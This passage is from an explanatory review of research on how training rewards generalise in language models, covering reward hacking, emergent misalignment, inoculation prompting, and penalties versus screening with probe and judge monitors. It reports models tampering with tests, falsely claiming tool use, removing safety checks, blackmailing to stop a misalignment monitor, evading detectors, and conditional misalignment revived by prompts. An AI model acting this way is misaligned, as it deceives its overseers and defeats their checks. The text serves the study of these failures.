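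These effects are large, but they were again measured against the model before training. The tasks also came from one generator and shared a layout, so a serious-harm task may have resembled the training tasks in nearly every way except the harm. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed hardly any spread from unsupervised minor hacks to supervised serious ones.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied collection of programming tasks with exploitable tests. They used reinforcement learning and gave the models no examples to imitate. Both models learned to cheat, and they cheated more than they had before this training on several kinds of new task, including a chess game against a strong program. But they missed opportunities that seemed obvious to the experimenters. In one maze task, the models could have found and exploited the file that calculated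 their score, but they rarely looked for it. When they did look, they exploited it. They tended to try the first trick they thought of and then stop.

Khursheed and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-OSS 20b on part of the same collection and found a similar pattern. They tested the model on programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an honest solution can't pass. Its rate of hacking rose from 3% to 38% on short, self-contained problems, but only slightly on problems from real software projects and on the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks. The models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) also carried their hacking over to harder programming problems, at rates of 10% to 14%.

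A low rate of hacking on new tasks can mean either that the model doesn't know how to cheat there or that it isn't inclined to. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research organisation EleutherAI, separates these two explanations. Models were trained to imitate 13 kinds of exploit and tested on 13 others. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20b and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B each found about 35%. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used exploits about 25% of the time, and Qwen less than 5%. The two models had learned about the same ability from the same examples, but only GPT-OSS used it much without being asked.

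### From bad code to bad character

Cheating on one test and then on another is the same sort of behaviour, but training can also lead to bad behaviour of a different sort. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 answers to programming requests, all containing insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

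Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. They trained GPT-4o to imitate wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Copies trained to imitate correct advice did not become misaligned. Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. The reinforcement learning result is important because a reward is a single number and can't convey a malicious character to the model the way thousands of written examples might.

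They then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature that grew stronger in the misaligned models responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced the misalignment. The researchers suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining, including bad ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens a persona that would give such advice, along with the rest of that persona's behaviour.

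Rewarding wrong advice is extreme, so Wang and colleagues also studied ordinary reward hacking, with an unusually good control. They trained two copies of a model in the o3-mini family on the same programming tasks, one with a weak grader that missed cheating and the other with a strict grader. By the end of training, the copy with the weak grader cheated about 80% of the time, while the other almost never did. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which has 44 questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world.

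The copies did differ on narrower tests. When a question required tools the model didn't have, the hacking copy was more likely to give a confident answer anyway. It was also more likely to remove a safety check that stood in the way of its task. The unfounded answers became more common in the hacking copy during training and less common in the control, so comparing the hacking copy only with the original model would have understated the difference. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o was trained to imitate 6,000 examples of hacking. It also scored 0% on the main test but did worse on the narrower ones.

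Pretending to have used a tool is fairly close to pretending to have solved a problem, since both are false claims of success. The rewarded behaviour in this experiment seems to have spread to similar false claims and not to malice in general. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack in the company's real coding environments became broadly misaligned, for instance cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging work.

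Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They told the models about three hacks, either in the prompt or by training them on about 70,000 invented documents, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where the hacks worked. The controls had the same training with the hacks disabled. Most models learned to hack, but the misalignment was inconsistent. One version of Olmo 7B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, misbehaved 65% of the time on the Frame Colleague test but 2.5% of the time on Betley's questions.

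Some of the misalignment didn't come from reward, because in two of the four models the invented documents raised it before reinforcement learning began. The Olmo 7B control also became slightly more misaligned even though it couldn't hack, which makes it harder to attribute the other copies' misalignment to hacking.

Yudelson and Ivanov ran the same kinds of misalignment test on their two models and found essentially no change, although both models developed emergent misalignment when trained to imitate insecure code. Their best guess is that the rewards taught a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition. They used no invented documents, which might have taught the models to think of hacking as a single trait with sinister associations. However, MacDiarmid's team did get misalignment without such documents when it described the hacks in the prompt. Yudelson and Ivanov also say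 that their training may have been too weak.

### When the rewarded behaviour is a good one

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested at OpenAI whether good behaviour learned from a narrow set of tasks spreads to others, as bad behaviour can. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning tasks with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution, and compared it with a model trained on only the usual tasks with the same amount of computing. The first model did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

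A second experiment was a harder test of spread, because the rewarded conversations were all about health. The model trained on them beat the control on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It scored 0.400 on a test of whether models avoid cheating at impossible programming tasks, compared with 0.136 for the control (higher is better). The health-trained model evidently still had a serious problem with cheating, but the health conversations had taught it nothing about programming tests. Both models had the same training for the other 95% of the computing, so the health conversations are the likely cause of the difference.

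Khursheed and colleagues had less success. While rewarding their models for hacking in code, they mixed in ordinary questions about the models' written principles and rewarded answers that followed those principles. One of the principles was never to game an evaluation. The models learned to hack just as much as they did without the extra questions. The result probably differed because these models were being rewarded for cheating in code at the same time, which worked against anything from the questions that might have spread to programming.

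Skills also spread to very different degrees. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer system will respond to an action. Reinforcement learning on command-line sessions alone raised the model's score on them by 14.2 points, and its scores on search by 11.8, software engineering by 11.5 and a set of tool calls with a different format by 5.0. But in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), two small Qwen models learned to act in simulated settings and improved little in settings where they had not trained. Their scores rose by 79 and 65 points in AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks. The average gain in untrained settings was only about 3.4 points. After training on simple instruction-following tasks called BabyAI, the larger model's score in a simulated online shop fell from 28.59 to 10.25.

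Both experiments compared each model only with itself before training, so we can't tell from either how much of the change came from the particular tasks. The difference may arise because predicting a system's response takes much the same knowledge in each case, whereas a good move in a household game is useless in a shop.

### What makes the spread wide or narrow

These results broadly fit the feature-overlap account, in which the effect of a reward spreads to situations where the behaviour relies on the same weights. Training on flattery led to hacking on the tasks most like flattery, and hacking in code spread mainly to other coding tasks. Overlap could also explain emergent misalignment, if giving bad car advice and suggesting bank robbery draw on the same internal persona.

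The account also helps to explain why penalties limit spread. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS 20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain words. Harmful answers to new requests in mathematical form rose from 8% to 82%. They rose somewhat when the requests looked like code, but hardly at all when the requests appeared in a story or in plain words. Because the reward depended on the form of the request, training favoured responding differently to different forms, as it does for a pigeon that is rewarded only when a tone is on. The experiment had no version without the penalty, so we don't know how far the behaviour would have spread without it.

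When there is no such penalty, the model's prior has more influence. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of policies, each specifying how to behave in different situations. Reinforcement learning strengthens the policies that earn the most on the training tasks. Suppose that before training, a model follows an honest policy 95% of the time, a policy of cheating only in code 4% of the time, and a policy of cheating everywhere 1% of the time. Rewarding cheating in code strengthens both cheating policies equally, because they behave the same way in code. If training eliminates the honest policy, the other two keep their four-to-one ratio, so the model always cheats in code and cheats 20% of the time elsewhere.

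A second model might start with those last two figures swapped. It would cheat in code as often as the first model, before and after training, but would end up cheating 80% of the time elsewhere. An observer who knew only the rewards and the models' behaviour in code could not tell the two apart. Real networks are not so neatly divided, but the example suggests why two models given similar rewards can behave so differently on other tasks.

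There is some direct evidence that the prior matters. When Wang and colleagues rewarded wrong answers, versions of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version. When they trained GPT-4o to imitate wrong answers, safety training made no clear difference. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model has to produce the behaviour itself. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, models that had first been taught a set of written principles still learned to hack in code, but then hacked about half as often as the ordinary model on the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks.

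The weakness of the overlap account is that anyone can say two tasks must share features once a behaviour has spread between them. This brings back the circularity that Shepard avoided with his pigeons. None of these experimenters calculated the overlap between tasks before training and used it to predict the spread. Wang and colleagues came closest. When they mixed bad examples into good ones, the feature linked to dubious characters grew noticeably stronger once 5% of the examples were bad. The misalignment score stayed at zero until at least 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad.

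## Language-model experiments: the same behaviour rewarded under different prompts and reasoning

A language model's answer follows a prompt and often a long passage of reasoning, and training adjusts the weights behind the reasoning as well as those behind the answer. Two models could therefore give the same answers, earn the same rewards and learn different things. Similarly, if a dog stares at a roast, then leaves it alone and comes when called, the biscuit it gets for coming also follows the staring, and the dog may well spend more time near the table afterwards. Experimenters test for this effect in language models by holding the rewarded behaviour fixed and changing the prompt or the reasoning that comes with it.

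### Honest answers that made a model hack more

In 2025, researchers tried to turn a model into a reward hacker by training it only on honest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems along with the tests for each. One test was always wrong, so the model could pass them all only by writing a special case for it. In the prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write that special case, and warned that it would not be rewarded otherwise. Under this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time.

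The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem using a prompt that encouraged hacking, and kept only the honest ones. They then trained the model to reproduce the remaining 146 answers, including the reasoning, in response to the same prompt without the encouragement. Afterwards the model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they trained on honest answers but left the encouragement in the prompt, the model hacked less often than before. Both versions learned from honest answers, so the change of prompt must account for much of the difference.

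The reasoning in the training answers suggests how this happened. Half of the answers mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. Such remarks were a natural response to the encouraging prompt, but with that instruction removed, the model was learning to bring up the tests without being asked.

A rough calculation shows how training on honest answers could make a model hack more often. Suppose that under the plain prompt the model thinks about the tests in 10% of its answers, hacks in 30% of those, and hacks in 1% of the rest. Overall, it hacks about 4% of the time. Half of the training answers mention the tests, so suppose that training raises the 10% to 50%. All of those answers end honestly, so suppose that training also lowers the 30% to 15%. The model now hacks 8% of the time. But if it had already been thinking about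 the tests in 90% of its answers, the same training would have cut its hacking from 27% to 8%. Only the share of training answers that mention the tests comes from the experiment; the other figures are assumed or calculated from those assumptions. The researchers did find, though, that these answers reduced hacking in two other models that had hacked often to begin with.

This experiment used supervised fine-tuning on selected answers, not reinforcement learning. Selecting answers acted partly like a reward, but ordinary reinforcement learning updates the model under the same prompt that produced its answers, as did the version of the experiment that led to less hacking. The researchers thought that training under a different prompt was almost certainly not why leading models hack. Their result is a counterexample to the belief that a developer who labels every final answer correctly has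 nothing more to worry about.

One reader suspected that discarding hacks had also removed the problems where the model naturally tended to hack, leaving reasoning about hacking only where there was little to gain from it. The researchers replied that with ten attempts per problem, they could usually find an honest answer even where hacking was common. Another reader doubted that the remaining answers were all honest, since a language model had sorted them. The researchers had checked many of them by hand and removed two or three hacks that the sorting model had missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which didn't need a model to sort the answers.

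Others asked whether the quoted reasoning was typical. The researchers picked ten answers at random and judged two to be as suspicious as their published examples, one borderline and seven innocent. Another objection concerned their most striking result, that training on honest answers with the prompt changed produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. The model trained on hacks is a weak baseline because it had trained with the encouraging prompt and may have learned mainly to obey it.

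The most useful test not yet run would be to delete the reasoning and train on the programs alone. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the whole cause. The researchers agreed that this was worth doing. One commenter pointed out that even if the reasoning is the cause, training might not strengthen the process that originally produced it. An update makes the same text more likely through whatever change to the weights does so most easily, and this could work through a different process from the one that wrote the text. It is therefore safer to predict that the model will repeat a line of reasoning than that it will have the same motive for it.

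### Inoculation prompting

If removing an encouragement from the prompt before training can spread a behaviour, adding one might contain it. Tan et al. and Wichers et al. introduced this idea, called inoculation prompting, in 2025. The developer adds an instruction during training that asks for or allows the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when people use the model. For example, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes training on reckless sports advice under a prompt that describes the model as giving dangerous advice about extreme sports.

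One reason this could work is that, in the update formula for a simple learner, rewarding a behaviour changes the weights in proportion to how improbable the behaviour was. Suppose a model hacks with probability 0.05 under a plain prompt and 0.9 under an encouraging one. Rewarding a hack then changes the weights in proportion to 0.95 in the first case and only 0.1 in the second, because the encouraging prompt has already made the hack likely. Some of the change under the encouraging prompt will also depend on features of that prompt that are missing later.

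MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models became broadly misaligned after learning to hack, proposed as a second reason that pretraining text links hacking with bad character. On this account, a model that hacks against its developers' wishes is acting like a character that would also lie or sabotage. This doesn't apply if the developers asked it to hack, because it is then just cooperating.

These two explanations lead to different measures of success. Under the first, the model should stop hacking once the prompt is gone. *Countdown-Code* reports that two Qwen models hacked close to 100% of the time during training with a suggestive sentence in the prompt, and almost never hacked after the experimenters removed it. This protection isn't dependable in reinforcement learning. In another experiment with a small Qwen model, some inoculated runs rarely hacked by the end, while others hacked almost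 all the time.

Under the second explanation, the model may keep hacking, but the hacking should no longer spread into broader misconduct. MacDiarmid's team found that inoculation reduced this spread by 75% to 90%. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### The same hacks, described as acceptable

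Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested the second explanation with reinforcement learning on Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct programs failed. The prompt described two hacks for passing the tests without solving the problem. Some runs used this prompt alone, and others added one of two inoculation prompts. One said that the model's only goal was to make the grading script pass. The other said that hacking would help developers find weaknesses in their tests, and that it counted as aligned behaviour here. A control group trained on a repaired version of the task in which the hacks didn't work. Each condition had five runs.

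Jose and Stastny measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor, which put the model through 101 scenarios and rated behaviours such as deceiving users and helping people do harm. In the ninth test, Monitor Disruption, the model found out that a system for detecting misalignment was about to be deployed, and it had material it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the deployment. In the tenth, Frame Colleague, a trading assistant could expand its own role by inventing a violation by a human colleague.

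The models that learned to hack ended up hacking almost every time, with or without an inoculation prompt. Models trained without the prompt became more misaligned as they hacked more often, while models trained with it had misalignment scores close to those of models that had never learned to hack. Both groups gave much the same answers during training, so nobody could have predicted from the answers alone which group would misbehave elsewhere.

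Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, since developers may not control all of its later training. They wrote about 56,000 fictional documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws. One was a magazine article from a future in which hacking had become the basis of trustworthy AI. They trained Llama on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary text.

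Training on the documents appeared to work. The model described hacking favourably when asked about it, continued to do so when another model argued against it for four turns, and judged its own hacks more favourably than the original model did. Jose and Stastny then ran the same reinforcement learning with no inoculation prompt. The resulting models were more misaligned than those not trained on the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

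There are 126 ways to divide the nine scores into a group of four and a group of five, and only the actual division gives so large a difference between the averages. The probability of such a result by chance is therefore 1 in 126, or about 0.8%.

Part of the gap existed before any reward, however. The documents alone raised the Monitor Disruption score from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons that Jose and Stastny could not fully explain. Critics have also called the kind of scenario it uses unrealistic. Leaving that test out gives a better picture of what the rewards contributed:

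| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase is about four times as large in the second row. Some of that increase may come from reinforcement learning in general, because the document-trained model also rose to 0.334 on the repaired task, where it couldn't hack. The difference between 0.334 and 0.432 is therefore the better estimate of what hacking added. In the first row, the effect on the original model is modest on these nine measures, so the claim that hacking made it broadly misaligned depends quite heavily on the blackmail scenario.

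The document-trained model also learned to hack sooner, usually within 10 to 15 training steps, but this probably doesn't explain its higher scores. GRPO makes no further change once every answer in a group is a hack, so a model that starts hacking early doesn't keep receiving updates for it. Consistent with this, the model's misalignment stayed flat after that point.

To check that documents could affect later training at all, Jose and Stastny wrote a second set of about 19,000, claiming that AI systems that hack tend to judge actions by their consequences. This link was new to Llama. After training on the documents and then being rewarded for hacking, the model gave many more answers that judged actions by their consequences. The documents or the rewards alone had little effect.

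Jose and Stastny think that documents can create a new association but can't easily override one already established in pretraining, such as the one between hacking and bad character. The documents may even have strengthened the old association by mentioning hacking so often. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that they tested only one model on one set of problems, and that a larger or better-designed set of documents might work. Still, a developer who had interviewed this model before training would have been badly misled, because it approved of hacking on every measure they used, yet rewarding it for hacking made it worse than a model without that view.

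Inoculation prompting still worked on the document-trained model, though one of the two prompts was unreliable. So the same idea was more effective when given as an instruction during the rewarded task than when the model had learned it beforehand.

### Whether the behaviour is gone or waiting for a cue

Golechha and colleagues got inconsistent results on hacking and misalignment, and reported no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny used two of the same misalignment tests but a different model and different problems, so it isn't clear why their results differed. A prompt that protects one model may not protect another.

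Another criticism is that even where inoculation seems to succeed, the behaviour may return under similar prompts, because the method works by linking the behaviour to a prompt. Bouton's rats similarly resumed lever-pressing after a change of chamber.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for this pattern in several models. They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate insecure code under a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. Without such a prompt, the model behaved well on the usual misalignment questions. It misbehaved under the original prompt, but also under harmless ones, such as a prompt that called it a maximally truth-seeking AI. These harmless prompts had no such effect on the untrained model or on a copy trained on secure code.

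A prompt could bring back a trained behaviour even when it meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The 90 questions shared an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Inoculating it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing nearly eliminated these answers in most runs. With that instruction back in the prompt, the rate rose to almost 100%. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back in many cases.

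These were supervised experiments, and most used answers that another model had written. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, usually with reasoning attached, so Dubiński and colleagues tested those two features separately. They trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. Under the same prompt, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Training on its own answers also removed the effect of similar and opposite prompts. Qwen3-32B, however, gained little from training on its own answers.

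Reasoning also reduced misalignment. After ordinary training on another model's answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the original prompt. The figure was 3.1% when the training answers came with reasoning that explained why the model was giving a wrong answer. Most of this improvement remained when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the empty markers around it, which gave 6.3%. The ordinary answers and those written with reasoning came from slightly different set-ups, so the clean comparison is between 6.3% and 3.1%. An innocent explanation made bad answers less harmful to learn from, whereas in the 2025 experiment reasoning about tests led a model to learn hacking from honest answers.

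Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in two more familiar remedies. One is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. A version of GPT-4o trained on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary conversation gave almost no misaligned answers under a normal prompt. When the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code, 22.3% were misaligned. The other remedy is to train the model on good examples afterwards. After 10,000 of these, the rate under the code-like prompt fell to 0.41%, still above the original model's rate of zero.

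A model trained with an inoculation prompt may misbehave less without it partly because the prompt is missing, and not because of what the prompt said. Riché and Warncke have argued that any fixed prompt would produce some of the effect, since the model learns to behave one way when the text is there and another way when it isn't. The proper control is therefore a model trained under a fixed prompt unrelated to the behaviour.

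Africa and Holmes accept that inoculation hides behaviour and try to hide it better. They invented a token that users can't type, taught the model to associate it with the unwanted behaviour, and used it in place of an English inoculation prompt. A developer would delete the token before releasing the model. In their tests, models trained with an improved form of ordinary inoculation gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time when given an English inoculation prompt. With the new method, the rate was at most 8%. The method also worked for reward hacking but failed for sycophancy and harassment. Someone with access to the weights could still recover part of the behaviour in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that deleting the token made the behaviour harder to elicit but didn't remove it from the model.

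### Telling the model how the grader works

The approaches so far use a prompt to keep bad behaviour out of normal use. A developer might also use one to get better behaviour than a flawed reward would otherwise teach. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) added a description of the grader to each training prompt, then described a better grader when they tested the model.

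One experiment used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 for disagreeing and s for agreeing, where s measured how easily flattery influenced the grader. The value of s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If those values were equally likely, agreeing with a wrong answer would earn 1 on average, the same as disagreeing, and agreeing with a right answer was always rewarded. A model that didn't know s could therefore agree with everyone without lowering its average reward.

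Some models saw the value of s in the prompt, so they could learn that agreeing with a wrong answer was rewarded only when the grader was easily flattered. When tested with s at zero, a value that never appeared in training, these models wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained without s in the prompt. Models trained with random values in the prompt wrongly agreed 47.6% of the time, so the extra text alone did not explain the drop. The 21.6% is an average of nine runs, of which six learned to use the value of s and three stayed as sycophantic as before.

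A second experiment used supervised fine-tuning on politically slanted articles. A model trained with labels that correctly named each article's slant, then given an "unbiased" label at test time, was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels reduced the loss of even-handedness but did not prevent it. In both experiments, giving the model information about the feedback changed what it learned from that feedback.

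### Penalising hacks or dropping them

A developer who can detect hacks has a more direct option than changing the prompt. The training software can penalise the hacks or drop them from training, a method researchers call screening. Both approaches prevent a detected hack from earning a reward, but they teach the model different things.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem, of which two are correct, two are hacks and four are honest but wrong. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. If nobody detects the hacks, they also earn 1. The GRPO advantages are then as follows, assuming that a penalised hack scores −1 and that the software recalculates the average after dropping hacks:

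| Treatment of hacks | Correct answers | Hacks | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Penalised | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Dropped | +1.41 | no update | −0.71 |

A penalty directly trains the model against hacking. If a hack is dropped from training instead, its probability changes only through what the model learns from its other answers, which may have something in common with the hacks. If every successful answer to a problem was a hack, dropping them leaves only failures with equal scores, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

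One early experiment compared penalties with screening, using a detector that was always right. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was learning to solve programming problems that it could also pass by overriding the test. It finished with almost no hacking under penalties, but under screening hacking rose gradually to 0.9%, even though no hack ever contributed to training. Answers that solved the problem and also tried to override the test counted as correct, so training could still reinforce the attempt, and such attempts did become more common. This is a smaller-scale example of the perfect-labels problem in reinforcement learning.

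Real detectors make mistakes, and the size of a penalty then matters. In this task, a properly formatted answer earned 0.5 and passing the tests earned 3. Suppose a flagged answer loses 3 and the detector is wrong at random 10% of the time. A hack earns

0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

on average. An honest attempt at a problem that the model solves with probability p earns

0.5 + 3p − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 + 3p

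Hacking therefore earns more reward on average on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time, even though the detector is right nine times out of ten. A larger penalty would change this, but it would also increase the punishment for honest answers that the detector flags by mistake.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied the same task with ten runs per condition and two realistic detectors: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a larger language model used as a judge. With either detector, simple penalties gave limited protection, and most runs still ended in hacking. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but also increased the incentive to learn answers that the detector would miss. With the most aggressive design, 40% of runs broke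 down and produced hardly any correct answers.

Screening stopped the model from learning to shift its internal activity away from what the probe recognised, presumably because a dropped answer brings no penalty to avoid. Some hacking remained, because the model could still be rewarded for hacks the probe had missed from the start. Screening had no advantage with the language-model judge. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend dropping flagged answers when the detector is a probe, which qualifies the earlier result in favour of penalties.

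The choice of problems also mattered. Without any detector, all ten runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. A likely reason is that GRPO gives a success a larger advantage when successes are rare, and on easier problems the model already finds correct answers that earn as much as a newly discovered hack.

The recommendations transferred unevenly to other tasks. In a medical chat task, the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A probe with simple penalties didn't reduce this sycophancy. Screening, combined with a more sensitive detector and easier problems, cut it by about 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. In a biography-writing task, where a model could score well by inventing facts, the same changes reduced hacking by only 9 points, and screening did slightly worse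 than a penalty. The probe caught 68% of the invented facts in its own training examples, but only about 30% of those the model produced during its own training.

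## When the learner is a different model or was trained on different data

Most experiments on reward and generalisation train a model and then test the same one. But developers regularly replace their models, so they often have to predict how one model will behave from the rewards that another received. They may give the new model the same rewards on the same tasks, but it starts with a different prior. Or they may train it on text that the rewarded model wrote, and it can then pick up a behaviour without ever receiving the reward.

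### Eight models and one flawed test

*Countdown-Code* covers both cases. It uses the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model receives a problem file and a test file, and returns edited versions of both. It earns the reward if the test passes, so it can either solve the problem or tamper with the files. The researchers also checked each answer against the original problem, so they knew when a model had passed the test without solving the problem.

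They first used GRPO to train eight open models on this reward, six from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family. Two of the Qwen models learned to hack, while the other six models improved at the arithmetic instead. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the two that hacked had 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and the six that didn't hack included models of both sizes. A developer who had tried only one model could have concluded either that the reward was safe or that it taught cheating.

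The six honest models may never have tried the hack. If so, a flawed reward may do no harm until something makes a model more likely to find the flaw.

### Fewer than 200 copied hacks

To see whether imitation could do this, the researchers used o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, to generate about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Developers often filter examples this way, but the filter had the same flaw as the reward. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes tampered with the files, and those answers passed too. There were fewer than 200 of them, about 1.2% of the examples. The researchers trained the models to imitate the whole set and then gave them the same reward as before.

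After the imitation stage, the models still almost never hacked, but many began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to hack when rewarded directly, eventually hacked over 96% of the time. Of the four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, only Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Two of the smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, hacked less than 20% of the time.

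The researchers then removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B. The model hardly hacked, and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than in any other version of the experiment. So the earlier hacking was caused by the hacks in the examples, not by imitation in general. Only about one example in 80 had contained a hack, and the reward was the same throughout.

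A rough calculation suggests how so few examples could have such a large effect. Suppose a model trained to imitate o4-mini hacks in 1.2% of its answers, as o4-mini does. A group of eight answers then has a 9% chance of containing at least one hack, compared with 0.08% if the model hacked only once in 10,000 answers. On a problem the model can't solve honestly, a single hack among eight answers gets the largest possible advantage. Since o4-mini cheated on problems it couldn't solve, a model that copied it would probably also hack mainly on problems where hacking gets the largest advantage.

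Some of the smaller models may have resisted because they saw too few hacks. The researchers tested this by training three of them on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three started hacking earlier when more of the examples were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time with any of the three sets, though it had stayed below 20% after imitating the full set. The 5% set had only 100 hacks, fewer than the full set, so their share of the examples seems to have mattered more than their number. However, the full set also gave the model far more practice at honest solutions. Souly and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a different setting, where roughly the same number of bad examples was enough regardless of the data set's size.

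Imitation can also make a model less likely to hack. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time when rewarded directly, but about 19% after imitating the set with 5% hacks. The two figures come from different kinds of measurement, so the comparison is rough. Still, the other 95% of that set were honest solutions, which probably made honest success more common and so reduced the advantage of hacking. The same examples can have opposite effects on learners with different starting tendencies. For example, honest answers made GPT-4o-mini hack more but made two other OpenAI models hack less.

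The copied examples also seem to have determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated o4-mini, disabled the test in nearly all of its hacks, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned from reward alone, always changed the problem into one that it could solve. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the whole reason. Qwen2.5-7B also cheated in a way other than the one it had copied. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it wrote programs that fitted only the visible tests, and these rose from 3% to 38% of the solutions that passed those tests. The researchers counted only this kind of cheating on HumanEval, so they could have missed others.

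The larger and smaller models are also hard to compare because the researchers trained them differently. They trained all the weights of the smaller models, but for the four larger ones they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. This difference can't explain why Llama-3.1-8B resisted, because the Qwen models of similar size were trained the same way. The researchers suggest that something in Llama's earlier training made the difference, but they don't know what.

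### Random rewards that improved a model's mathematics

The reward in *Countdown-Code* at least depended on what the model did. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether their answers were correct. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

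| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss for each answer) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters as much improvement as rewarding correct answers. Models from other families, Llama and OLMo2, mostly gained nothing from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse.

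Rewards assigned by coin toss don't favour any behaviour, so the law of effect gives no reason to expect a consistent change. Yet Qwen's accuracy rose by 21 points when it was trained with such rewards, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show that correct answers were rewarded.

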